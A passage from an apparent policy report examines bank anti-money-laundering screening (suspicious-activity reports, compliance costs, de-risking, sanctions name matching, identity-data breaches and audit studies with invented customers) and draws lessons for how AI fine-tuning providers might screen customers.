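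The denominators could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because criminal income goes unreported and the studies disagree about which crimes to include. This barely affects the conclusion, since even if the true amount laundered in 2009 was a fifth of the UN's estimate, the authorities seized only about 1% of it.

A more serious objection is that none of these figures measures the effect of screening. They include some money seized in cases where bank reports played no part, which overstates the system's effect, and they leave out money that criminals never made because they couldn't find a bank for it, which understates it. The three estimates do show that confiscation alone can't justify the system's cost.

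The authorities do much better when a victim tells them which payment to look for. FinCEN runs a rapid-response programme for businesses and people who have lost money to online fraud, often through faked emails about invoices. In fiscal 2025 victims reported losses of $362.6 million to the programme, and foreign partners froze $182.2 million of that, about half. The fraud had already happened by then, and the programme covers only a small part of all fraud. But speed and a specific lead evidently matter a lot, which is one reason AI providers should be able to switch off a tuned model within minutes of a credible complaint.

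### What the checks cost

The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. That is about $3,750 for each of the 640,000 suspicious activity reports they filed, or about $94,000 for each of the estimated 25,600 that police followed up. Both figures overstate the cost of suspicious activity reporting, because the $2.4 billion also paid for identity checks, staff training and more than 5.2 million cash reports.

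Estimates of the time needed for one suspicious activity report differ by a factor of about ten. FinCEN's official figure was 1.98 hours, but a Bank Policy Institute survey found an average of 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Applied to all 4.8 million reports in 2025, the first figure implies nearly 5,000 people working full-time and the second more than 50,000. The true number is probably in between, because the higher figure came from large banks and many reports come from smaller and simpler businesses.

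GAO looked at 11 banks of different sizes for its 2020 report. Their direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. The three smallest spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, and the three largest less than 1%. Checking customers' identities took the largest share of compliance costs, 29% on average, followed by suspicious activity and other reports at 28%. Eleven banks aren't a representative sample, but one would expect smaller banks to spend proportionally more, because every firm has to buy software and train staff however few customers it has. OpenAI or Google could absorb the cost of a screening department much more easily than a start-up that sells fine-tuning.

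These are only the costs to the banks. Customers bear others, above all when a bank closes their accounts.

### Why heavy fines produce useless reports

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argued that banks file so many reports because heavy fines push them to raise false alarms. He argued that the government can then overlook the real ones, so more reports can leave it with less information.

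His model starts from the fact that a bank knows more about its customers than the government does. For each transaction, the bank has some idea of the probability p that it is criminal. A report costs the bank c in staff time. If the bank stays silent and the transaction turns out to be criminal, it pays a fine F. Assume for simplicity that the government eventually discovers every missed case. Reporting is then the cheaper choice whenever

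p × F > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ F

The bank reports everything above a threshold of c ÷ F, so a higher fine lowers the threshold. With no fine, the bank would avoid the work and report nothing.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each report costs $1,000 and the police have time to investigate 100 reports. The bank handles 100 transactions with a 30% chance of being criminal, 1,000 with a 2% chance and 100,000 with a 0.01% chance. On average, 30, 20 and 10 transactions in these groups are criminal, for a total of 60.

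| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports anything above | Reports filed | Criminal cases among them | Precision | Cases found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30 |
| $100,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 50 | 4.5% | 4 or 5 |
| $20 million | 0.005% | 101,100 | 60 | 0.06% | almost certainly none |

At the highest fine, the bank reports every transaction, including every criminal's, and the police catch almost nobody. The bank still knows which 100 transactions looked most suspicious, but the police can't tell which they are from its reports. The bank also has less reason to investigate carefully, since it will report the transaction whatever the analyst concludes.

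Takáts proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $9,000 fee would raise the cost of a report to $10,000. With a $100,000 fine, this would raise the threshold from 1% back to 10%, and the bank would file only the 100 reports worth reading. With a $20 million fine, the fee would have to be nearly $2 million for the same result, so fees alone can't offset very heavy fines.

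Bankers describe their own behaviour in much the same way. Speaking for large banks, Greg Baer told Congress that compliance officers file "defensive" reports to protect themselves, and their examiners, in case a customer turns out to be a criminal (*Greg Baer Testimony*, 2017). He argued that examiners can count reports and read written procedures, but nobody measures whether a report helped the police. He told the Senate that under 10% of reports got any follow-up, and that banks were leaving whole regions and lines of business for fear of penalties (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). Baer was lobbying for lighter rules, but the incentive he described is real. The annual total of suspicious activity reports was almost two million when he testified in 2017 and has more than doubled since, though not all of that increase is defensive, because online fraud has also grown.

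The model assumes that police read through reports looking for leads, so every worthless report slows them down. It fits less well when an officer already has a suspect's name and searches the database for it, because irrelevant reports then do no harm. Government users ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, over 61 million of them through their agencies' own systems. The difference between these two uses may explain why tax investigators search the reports in nearly every case but start few cases from them.

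An AI law that punished providers heavily for each misused model, but never for turning away an honest customer, would give them the same incentive to be overcautious that banks have, and honest customers would fare worse. A bank that is unsure about a customer can file a report with FinCEN and keep the customer, but a fine-tuning provider has no equivalent agency to report to, so it would protect itself by refusing customers it was unsure about, including honest ones.

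### Does enforcement deter criminals or move them?

Defenders of AML rules say that the main benefit doesn't show up in seizure figures. A drug dealer who can't bank his earnings has to store cash, pay smugglers or give a professional launderer a cut, and some people may therefore decide that crime isn't worth it.

The claim is hard to test. Joras Ferwerda, a Dutch economist, tried to in *The Economics of Crime and Money Laundering* (2009) by comparing the strength of AML policy with crime levels in 17 countries. Countries with stronger policies had less crime, and co-operation with other countries seemed to matter most. But the sample is small, and a country with honest and competent officials will probably have both good AML laws and low crime, even if neither causes the other.

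A study of Colombia has a better design. In 2008 the country introduced new AML controls for its banks, aimed at drug money. In *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams compared municipalities that had a lot of drug trafficking with others, before and after the change. Deposits fell in the trafficking areas. Since the new rules applied nationwide, the difference between the two groups is fairly good evidence that dirty money left the banks, though it doesn't show that trafficking declined. The controls also did harm outside the trafficking areas. Banks that had relied on deposits from those areas cut their lending elsewhere, and small firms that borrowed from these banks lost sales and jobs.

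The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international AML standard, keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) examined monthly records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. It found that the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10% after the country was added to the list, while the number it sent didn't change. SWIFT records don't separate criminal payments from legitimate ones, and most of the missing payments may well have been legitimate.

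There is reasonable evidence that enforcement drives money out of banks and weaker evidence that it reduces crime. Displacing the money still does some good if the alternative is worse for the criminal. Cash is bulky and easy to steal, and a launderer's cut can be large. A refused fine-tuning customer who turns to an open-weight model faces no comparable drawbacks, and loses only convenience and whatever extra capability the hosted model had.

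### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

The US Treasury now shares much of the critics' diagnosis. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rules should focus on national security and higher-risk areas, in remarks quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. A year later FinCEN proposed rewriting the requirements for banks' AML programmes. Bessent complained in the announcement that Washington had asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork".

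The proposal would let banks move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. It would also separate the design of a programme from its operation. Once a bank had set up a sound programme, regulators could bring certain actions over how the bank ran it only for the most serious failings, and only after consulting FinCEN (FinCEN 2026). In terms of Takáts's model, this would lower the expected fine for an isolated missed report, so banks would have less reason to file defensively. Simply making reports quicker to write would have the opposite effect, because it would lower the threshold for filing one.

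The Federal Reserve, which had stayed out of the April proposal, published a matching one in July for the banks it supervises. The programme rule was still a proposal in late October, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Bessent told lawmakers in September that the Treasury was also considering higher thresholds for suspicious activity and cash reports, and some allowance for how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). FinCEN's analysis for GAO suggests that if both thresholds had been twice as high in 2018, banks would have filed 65% fewer cash reports but only 21% fewer suspicious activity reports. Police agencies told GAO that they would lose intelligence, while some industry associations welcomed the savings.

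Regulators have also tried to make the system more transparent to customers. Banks still may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, but in September 2026 five agencies said in a joint statement that banks may discuss the underlying facts. For example, a bank may ask a customer where some funds came from, or say that it closed an account over suspected fraud. An AI developer could give a rejected applicant similar information without revealing how its detection works.

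Enforcement remains strict in some areas. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations. This was the agency's largest such penalty against a broker-dealer and its second against this firm. Along parts of the Mexican border, money-transfer businesses and similar firms must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, a range that starts well below the national reporting threshold.

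In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from the Corporate Transparency Act's requirement to tell the government who owns them. Banks must still find out who owns a company that opens an account. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reported that a proposal of 17 November 2026 would specify what banks must collect about each owner and confirm that they can ask for more. The proposal would also free banks from repeating the check each time the same company opens another account. An AI developer that wants to know who owns an American start-up can't look it up in a federal register, so it will have to ask the start-up and check the documents it gets back.

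## Costs to honest customers: closed accounts, exclusion and leaked identity data

Bank screening also burdens customers. A bank that misjudges an honest customer may refuse to open an account, hold up a payment for months or close an account the customer depends on. Customers who pass still hand over documents that a thief could use. In Britain, the number of customers banks drop over financial crime concerns has risen tenfold in eight years, but nobody has measured how many of those decisions were mistakes.

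### Why banks drop customers they don't suspect

The fines that push banks to file defensive reports also give them a reason to drop customers who are probably honest, since the customer bears most of the harm from a refusal. Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers, a practice called de-risking, because checking them costs more than the banks earn from them.

Take a hypothetical charity that sends aid to Syria and pays its bank £500 a year in fees. Enhanced due diligence on the charity costs the bank £400 a year. The bank also sees a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a £5 million fine. Its expected yearly profit is:

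fees − checks − (chance of a fine × fine) = £500 − £400 − (0.0001 × £5,000,000) = −£400

The bank closes the account without counting what the charity loses. Suppose there are 10,000 such charities, and going without an account costs each honest one £10,000 a year. Closing all the accounts would save the banks £4 million a year and cost honest charities about £100 million. That would be worthwhile only if the one bad account would have done harm on a similar scale.

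Without the risk of a fine, the bank would make £100 a year and keep the charity as a customer. If the checks cost £600, it would close the account even with no risk of a fine. Both costs are part of an American dispute over who is to blame for de-risking. The US Treasury (2023) consulted more than three dozen organisations for its De-risking Strategy and concluded that profitability was the main factor. The law firm Davis Polk objected in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* that this played down the cost of compliance and the risk of enforcement. Both affect profitability, so the disagreement is really about whether the government could fix the problem. The Treasury said it had little power over banks' business decisions, but regulators do influence how much checking banks do and how heavily banks are penalised for mistakes.

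Banks drop whole groups of customers because assessing each customer's risk takes time and knowledge. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, collected banks' explanations for its *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on ‘de-risking’* (2022). Some banks admitted that they didn't understand how charities with trustees and beneficiaries in several countries worked, or didn't know enough about gambling and financial technology firms. The banks that replied denied dropping entire categories of customers, but the EBA concluded from other evidence that this was not always true.

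Small fine-tuning customers would look unprofitable even sooner than small charities. A tuning job can cost less than a dollar, so a provider that paid someone to review every applicant would lose money on students and hobbyists even if it faced no risk of a fine.

### How many accounts banks close

British banks ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons in 2024/25, compared with 45,091 in 2016/17. The figures come from *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), a freedom-of-information reply from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks. Most of the increase came by 2020/21, when the total reached 340,133. It dipped to 317,290 in 2022/23 before rising again. Banks count a customer if financial crime was the main reason for ending the relationship, so the total includes real fraudsters as well as honest people who looked suspicious.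 Growth in online fraud may explain part of the rise.

The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) gives rates instead of totals, based on what 34 firms reported doing between July 2022 and June 2023. Because the data were patchy, the FCA published only the range for the middle half of firms, not averages.

| Type of account | Applications refused | Accounts suspended | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
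| Personal | 0.1% to 6.7% | 0.1% to 2.3% | 0.2% to 3.4% |
| Business | 0.2% to 11.4% | 0.05% to 1.8% | 1% to 6.9% |
| Basic (no fees or overdraft) | 1% to 35.7% | 0.03% to 1.8% | 0.4% to 1.8% |

The FCA's follow-up, *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), found that the wide range mostly reflected how banks kept their records. Some banks ran their crime checks before an applicant reached the basic-account form, so those refusals didn't count as refusals of a basic account. This makes the 35.7% less alarming than it looks for accounts meant for people who can't get any other kind.

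Small businesses seem to fare worse than individuals. Parliament's Treasury Committee published figures it obtained from eight banks in *New de-banking figures show more than 140,000 business accounts closed* (2024). The banks had closed 2.7% of their small-business accounts within a year, or 141,620 out of about 5.3 million, according to The Press and Journal. Some of these accounts were unused. The banks attributed at least 4,214 closures, about 3%, to "risk appetite", according to the committee's *Small businesses are facing ‘needlessly tougher’ circumstances*. That category is probably the closest to de-risking, but a closure recorded under "financial crime" could also be based on a general worry about the customer's trade.

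The best clue to how many of these customers were honest comes from complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms. It found for the customer in 36% of account-closure complaints in the latest year covered by Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee publishes information from FOS showing increase in debanking complaints* (2024), up from 27% or less in each of the three years before. Complaints about closures involving financial crime or politically exposed people had almost trebled since 2020/21. Applying the 36% to all closures would be wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to complain, and a bank can lose a case for handling a justified closure badly. But many people whom a bank wrongly drops never complain.

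Banks' own records don't reliably show how many customers they turn away or why. The FCA found that many firms had filed large numbers of refusals and closures under "other", and that several changed their stated reasons after rereading the files. Many couldn't say how many customers from a given line of business they had turned away. The EBA said that nobody could quantify de-risking in the EU because there were no comprehensive statistics. An AI provider could avoid this by recording a specific reason for each refusal from the start and having someone recheck a random sample.

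### Which customers lose out

Authorities in Britain, the EU and the United States identified many of the same groups. The US Treasury's strategy concentrated on small and medium-sized money-transfer and similar businesses, charities working in dangerous countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through American ones. The EBA heard from many of these groups, and also from diamond dealers, cryptocurrency firms and "accidental Americans", Europeans whom US tax law treats as American. Banks told the EBA they were also wary of cash businesses such as hairdressers and coffee shops. In Britain, the FCA added pawnbrokers, defence companies and adult entertainment.

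The EBA's evidence came largely from 293 replies to a public call, most of them from people and firms who said that banks had dropped them. We can't tell from this evidence which group suffers most, and a large share of the replies came from the diamond trade. Surveys give a better idea of how common the trouble is within a group. In a Charity & Security Network survey described in ACAMS Today, two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had difficulties with banks, and 15% had them constantly or regularly. The most common problem was delayed transfers, sometimes by several months. Account closures are rarer but harder to work around. More than a quarter of the money-transfer companies that answered a 2015 World Bank survey said they could no longer get banking services at all.

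Some of the workarounds are dangerous. Charities told the EBA that they had carried cash across borders into conflict areas, and a payment company described moving banknotes by plane or armoured car. Adult performers who lose a business account may have to take payments through a personal one, which reveals their real names to clients and exposes them to blackmail. These workarounds also make crime harder to detect, since no bank monitors cash moved this way. Similarly, a fine-tuning provider that turns away a customer can no longer inspect what they train.

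### Common names and missing documents

Sanctions lists name people and companies that banks may not serve. American AI companies must also obey US sanctions, so they would face the same problems as banks in matching customers' names to the lists.

Someone on a list may spell their name differently on an application, so screening software looks for near matches. One common measure counts how many letters it would have to change, add or remove to turn one name into another. "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" are two spellings of one Arabic name, and they differ by two letters. But "Hamed" and "Ahmed", which are different names, also differ by two, so a screen loose enough to match the first pair will also match the second. People with Arabic, Russian or Chinese names are wrongly matched most often, because their names have no single correct spelling in the Latin alphabet and the software has to accept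 looser matches to catch the variants.

Common names add to the problem. If 10,000 people in a country share a name with one person on the list, at least 9,999 of the matches are wrong. Comparing birth dates helps a lot. If the 10,000 were born on dates spread evenly over 60 years, the chance that any of them shares the listed person's exact birth date is less than half. If the list gives only a year of birth, about 167 people still match. Almost every alert from this kind of screening at large American banks is false, according to the Bank Policy Institute's survey.

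Some companies have screened people by name alone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court described how a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report showed that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. His wife had to buy the car instead. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names. The case concerned 8,185 people whose files carried similar alerts.

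Representatives of British Muslims told the FCA that banks were more likely to reject applicants with a "Muslim-sounding" name. The FCA reported this as a concern and gave no rejection rates, but name matching could have that effect without anyone intending it. A provider could check for this by comparing how often its software flags names of different origins and how many of those flags reviewers confirm.

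Other people fail screening because they lack the usual documents. Consumer groups told the FCA that banks had refused applicants who couldn't show a utility bill with their address on it. Some people with learning disabilities couldn't get an account because the bank assumed they needed someone with power of attorney. Several banks accepted other forms of identification but didn't make this clear to applicants. About 1.1 million British adults had no payment account in May 2022, although some of them didn't want one. Charities have more documents, but the forms don't suit them. Several charities said that all their signatories had to visit a branch together to change who could sign, while banks cited a charity with more than 100 trustees.

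An identity check for fine-tuning could exclude people such as a refugee with an expired passport or a research group with no registered company. Under British rules, banks are already not supposed to exclude customers who can't reasonably produce detailed evidence of identity. For an AI provider, a letter from a university might work as well as a utility bill, and would give more information about why the applicant wanted the model.

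### Reasons, notice and appeals

Governments have tried to protect honest customers by requiring banks to explain account closures, give more notice and submit to outside review. British regulations require a bank to give 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months, along with a clear and specific written reason (A&O Shearman, *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025). The rules took effect on 28 April 2026 and cover only contracts made since then (Sledge, *Lloyds Bank, HSBC and NatWest issue major customer rule update*, 2026). It is too early to know whether they have reduced mistaken closures.

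Banks reply, in some cases correctly, that secrecy law limits what they can say. A British bank, like an American one, generally may not tell customers that it has reported them. A British bank may also need consent from the National Crime Agency before making a payment, and the agency has seven days to decide. If it refuses, the payment stays blocked for another 31 days, which a court can extend to as many as 186. An honest business could therefore wait six months for its money without learning why.

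But laws against tipping off suspects don't justify everything the FCA found. They don't require a bank to record its reason as "other" in its own files, or stop it from telling a customer that the account was unprofitable, if that was the reason. Where no crime is suspected, British banks may lawfully refuse unprofitable customers, except for basic accounts.

The ombudsman offers a way round the conflict between secrecy and fairness, because its staff can examine a bank's confidential evidence without showing it to the customer and can order the bank to reopen the account. The share of complaints it upholds suggests that outside review finds errors. But the process is slow. The bank has eight weeks to answer a complaint about a closure before the customer can normally go to the ombudsman, which leaves about five weeks of a 90-day notice period. Most of the diamond traders who wrote to the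 EBA said they couldn't appeal, and the few who got a review could keep their accounts only by paying much higher fees.

A legal right to a basic account avoids some of these arguments. Britain's nine largest providers must offer basic accounts to eligible people and may refuse on only a few grounds, which don't include cost or reputation. They had 7.36 million basic accounts open in June 2023, but the FCA criticised banks for barely advertising them. France gives residents a right to an account, with quick appeals, and Belgium extends the right to businesses. Similarly, an AI provider could let almost anyone fine-tune a small, old model after a light check.

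EU law also gives legal residents a right to a basic account, but only if the bank can provide it without breaching its anti-money-laundering duties. The EBA found that the law didn't explain how to reconcile that right with those duties. According to Vixio's *Increased Awareness Fails To Quash EU’s De-Risking Practices, EBA Finds* (2023), the EBA's follow-up work found that regulators had become more aware of de-risking by 2023, but that de-risking hadn't changed significantly overall and had increased for some customers.

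The United States has gone further by threatening to punish unjustified refusals. President Trump's order of 7 August 2025 told bank regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance, so that they wouldn't encourage banks to drop customers over politics, religion or lawful business (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Guarantees Fair Banking for All Americans*, 2025). Regulators must also look for past and current policies of dropping customers on these grounds, and respond with measures such as fines (Texas Bankers Association, *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices*). Refusing a customer can therefore now cost a bank money too. But a bank can still drop the charity in the earlier example as unprofitable, as long as the charity's politics, religion or lawful work isn't the real reason.

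The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported on the nine largest in October 2026. All nine had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit services over customers' views or lawful business, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The restricted industries included coal, oil exploration and firearms. The head of the OCC called this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination, but the policies don't show how many customers the banks turned away. The preliminary findings in December 2025 identified no specific customers, according to Native Finance's *OCC Flags Debanking Practices at Nine Large Banks* (2025). The review period ends about a month after the order, too soon to show whether the order worked.

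The FCA reached a different conclusion in Britain. It reviewed case files and found no sign that banks had closed accounts over lawful political views, though it warned that poor records limited what it could establish. It also found that banks used "reputational risk" inconsistently, in one case against a customer with an old conviction for a non-violent offence.

American banks now complain of being trapped by changing rules. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *OCC releases preliminary findings from debanking investigation*, pointed out that the same regulator may later penalize a bank for following today's rules. AI providers would have the same complaint if one government punished them for serving a dangerous customer and the next punished them for refusing a lawful one.

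### Passports and face scans in storage

Customers who submit a passport or a face scan risk having it leaked, even if they pass every check. They can't replace their face after a leak, whereas they can change a stolen password in a minute and replace a passport in a few weeks.

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which is legally required to identify its customers, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer records. The stolen data covered nearly 70,000 people and included images of passports and driving licences. The criminals wanted to use it to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. Coinbase estimated the cost of the breach at between $180 million and $400 million.

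In October the chat service Discord said that attackers had broken into the systems of a customer support contractor and may have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users. The contractor used the photos to review appeals from users who disputed Discord's decisions about their age. Appeals protect people from wrong decisions, but requiring more documents for an appeal also increases the amount of identity data that can be stolen.

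In *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* (2026), Arlazarov argues that outside companies should receive and store less identity data. AI providers have more freedom to do this than banks, which must keep customer records for years. Once a provider has checked a passport, it could delete the image and keep only the name, the date and the result. To recognise a banned customer who came back, it could also keep a scrambled version of the passport number, made with a secret key stored elsewhere. Someone who stole the database without the key couldn't recover the number. Without the image, the provider couldn't re-examine the passport if it later suspected a forgery, so it might keep images a little longer for customers with access to its riskiest models.

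## Tests with invented customers: shell companies, banks and DNA orders

Screening takes customers' time and personal data whether or not firms do it properly. To test how well firms screen, researchers have posed as customers, sent requests that should trigger checks, and recorded the replies. In the largest tests, they approached banks and firms that sell shell companies. Many of these firms skipped the checks, and those that noticed a warning sign tended to ignore or refuse the customer instead of asking more questions.

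### Twenty-one consultants who didn't exist

A shell company has a legal identity but no real business. It can hold a bank account or own a house, and most shell companies do so lawfully. Criminals like them because police who trace dirty money to a shell company cannot identify the owner if nobody recorded who it is. Under the Financial Action Task Force's standard, authorities must be able to find the real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask their customers for identification.

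In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this around 2011 by sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 such firms in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants. Each said he wanted a company to cut his taxes and limit his liability, stressed confidentiality, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need. The researchers found the firms through Google, because no complete list exists. Almost half were American, and most of those received their emails in a separate experiment.

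The baseline consultants came from eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway and New Zealand. If English wasn't the consultant's first language, the researchers added a couple of mistakes to the email for realism. In the corruption version, the consultant lived in a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. Other versions cited the identification rule, mentioned legal penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers randomly assigned the emails to firms, so differences between the groups' average answers can be attributed to the wording.

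Two people independently classified each reply. Proper identification meant a certified copy of a government-issued photo document, such as a notarised passport scan.

### How the firms answered

Of the firms' replies, 48% offered a company without asking for proper identification, and 22% required no identification at all. One American firm told the customer to "provide the name you want for your new company, that's it". According to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), the other 52% were split between replies that asked for certified identification (about a quarter of all replies) and replies that turned the customer away (slightly more than a quarter).

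The table gives the results for the main versions of the email, as shares of all approaches.

| Email | Approaches | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for other ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International: baseline | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| International: cites the rule | 391 | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| International: mentions penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
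| International: offers extra money | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |
| International: corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| International: terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| United States: baseline | 829 | 72.6% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 11.1% |
| United States: mentions the tax authority | 553 | 79.9% | 9.8% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 7.6% |
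| United States: terrorism risk | 557 | 82.2% | 9.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.7% |

The apparent terrorist found it harder to get an anonymous company. But 63% of the firms that answered him asked for some form of identification, about the same as the 64% of firms that did so when answering the baseline consultant. The corruption signals didn't reduce anonymous offers, and they made firms less likely to ask for certified documents. Under a risk-based system, firms should have asked both customers more questions.

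Reminding firms of the rule made little difference, so ignorance of it probably wasn't the main problem. Mentioning international penalties also had no clear effect on anonymous offers. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service to American firms cut such offers from 11.1% to 7.6%, which suggests that firms respond to an enforcer they find credible. Here too, firms mostly showed more caution by not replying.

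The researchers concluded that customers could bribe a significant proportion of firms with extra money, but their evidence is mixed. Requests for certified identification fell from 18.9% to 14.2% when the customer offered a premium. Fewer firms offered anonymity as well, although that drop could be due to chance. Some firms may have taken the premium as a sign of a scam.

Silence is hard to interpret, because a firm that ignores a suspicious email has in effect screened the sender. The researchers therefore sent a harmless follow-up to every firm that hadn't answered, asking only whether it was still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Some of it did, since the terrorism email went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the baseline email.

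### Rich countries and tax havens

Findley and colleagues also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get an offer with no identification required:

Dodgy Shopping Count = 1 ÷ share of approaches that end in such an offer

In the international sample, 8.4% of approaches to incorporation services led to an offer of an anonymous company, or about one in 12. Getting an offer took an average of 7.8 approaches in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company. American incorporation services were laxer than those anywhere except Kenya, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American experiment asked for certified identification.

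Tax havens had faced heavy international pressure to tighten their rules. Several countries that regulate the firms that set up shell companies had almost perfect records on customer screening, whereas the United States didn't license these firms. Poor countries did better than rich ones, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. This is encouraging for AI, where a government would have only a handful of large hosted fine-tuning services to supervise.

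But the strictness of a jurisdiction's laws is a poor guide to what its firms do. In Findley and colleagues' first experiment, it accounted for about 17% of the variation in firms' behaviour. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails, after many governments had spent a decade tightening their rules. Offers of anonymous companies rose from 8.7% of approaches to 10%, and requests for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second list contained different firms, so the decline in compliance may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement.

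Public registers of company owners were a popular reform in that decade. Britain didn't verify the identities owners gave for its register, and one entry listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An AI developer that doesn't check the names and employers its customers enter would have similarly unreliable records.

### Real shell companies and 5,000 banks

Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so the team's test of banks used real companies. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early draft of the study, describes how the researchers registered companies around the world and truthfully described their owner's consulting work, without mentioning the experiment. They sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks, asking to open an account and asking what documents they would need.

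The researchers varied the risk mainly through the country of registration. Australia and New Zealand were the baseline, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled a risk of corruption, the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles signalled tax evasion, and Pakistan signalled terrorist financing. Some emails added a sentence saying, for instance, that the owner would not reveal his identity. They also varied the stated turnover from $500,000 to $30 million, to see whether banks would take more risks for a richer customer.

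Only 22.7% of the emails got a reply, but about 75% of banks had also ignored a harmless inquiry before the experiment. Emails that signalled terrorism or insisted on secrecy drew more refusals, but banks that stayed in contact did not ask these customers for more proof of identity. Turnover made no significant difference.

The draft called banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk, but the later abstract in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* describes them as moderately responsive to risk, with small effects. The team had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and they expected banks to be far more responsive, with more and larger differences between customers.

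In about a third of the replies that asked for documents, the bank didn't specify that they had to identify the company's real owner, so an employee's passport would have been enough, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Fine-tuning providers could make the same mistake, because the engineer who opens an account for a company may know little about who controls it.

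*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks behave this way because staff follow "organizational scripts", fixed routines for handling every applicant. The rules require junior employees to assess each customer, but the bank's manuals and checklists are meant to stop them improvising. British regulators had earlier found that over half of the banks they surveyed skipped required extra checks on high-risk customers, in some cases because the customer was "very nice".

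Tiered access can still work when screening is routine, provided the routine includes the tiers. A provider's software could block a high-risk tuning job until someone has recorded the owner's identity and the purpose of the work. This would ensure that someone asked the questions, but not that anyone thought about the answers, which is the harder part of a legitimacy check.

### From asking for a passport to checking it

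The shell-company tests counted a firm as compliant if it asked for the right document. They didn't test whether the firm would have noticed a forgery.

Online services usually check identity in three steps. The customer photographs a passport or driving licence, and software looks for signs of tampering. The customer then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photo on the document. Finally, a "liveness" test, such as turning the head, is meant to show that a real person is in front of the camera. A forger has to get past all three steps, each of which can fail separately.

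Generative AI has made forgery cheaper. In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks that criminals were using it to alter or create identity documents, and that some had used the fakes to open accounts, through which they laundered money. Banks often discovered the fakes only when they reviewed the application again. Tests by the US Department of Homeland Security have found that commercial identity-checking products vary widely in how well they work. Forgers' tools have also improved since 2024, so an old test score is a poor guide to how well a product works today.

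A criminal can get past even a perfect identity check by paying someone with a genuine passport to apply, because the document, face and name would all match. To return, a banned customer has to find another willing person or make another convincing forgery. That inconveniences a lone offender, but an organised group can treat it as a business expense. To catch a hired applicant, a provider needs other evidence, such as a payment card or network address that it has seen on a banned account.

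### Compliance and harm prevented

These experiments are better evidence than most of what we know about screening, because a researcher who invents the customer knows in advance how the firm should respond. Bank reports and seizures cover only the cases that somebody noticed. Researchers can also randomly vary the wording of their requests to learn what the firm reacts to.

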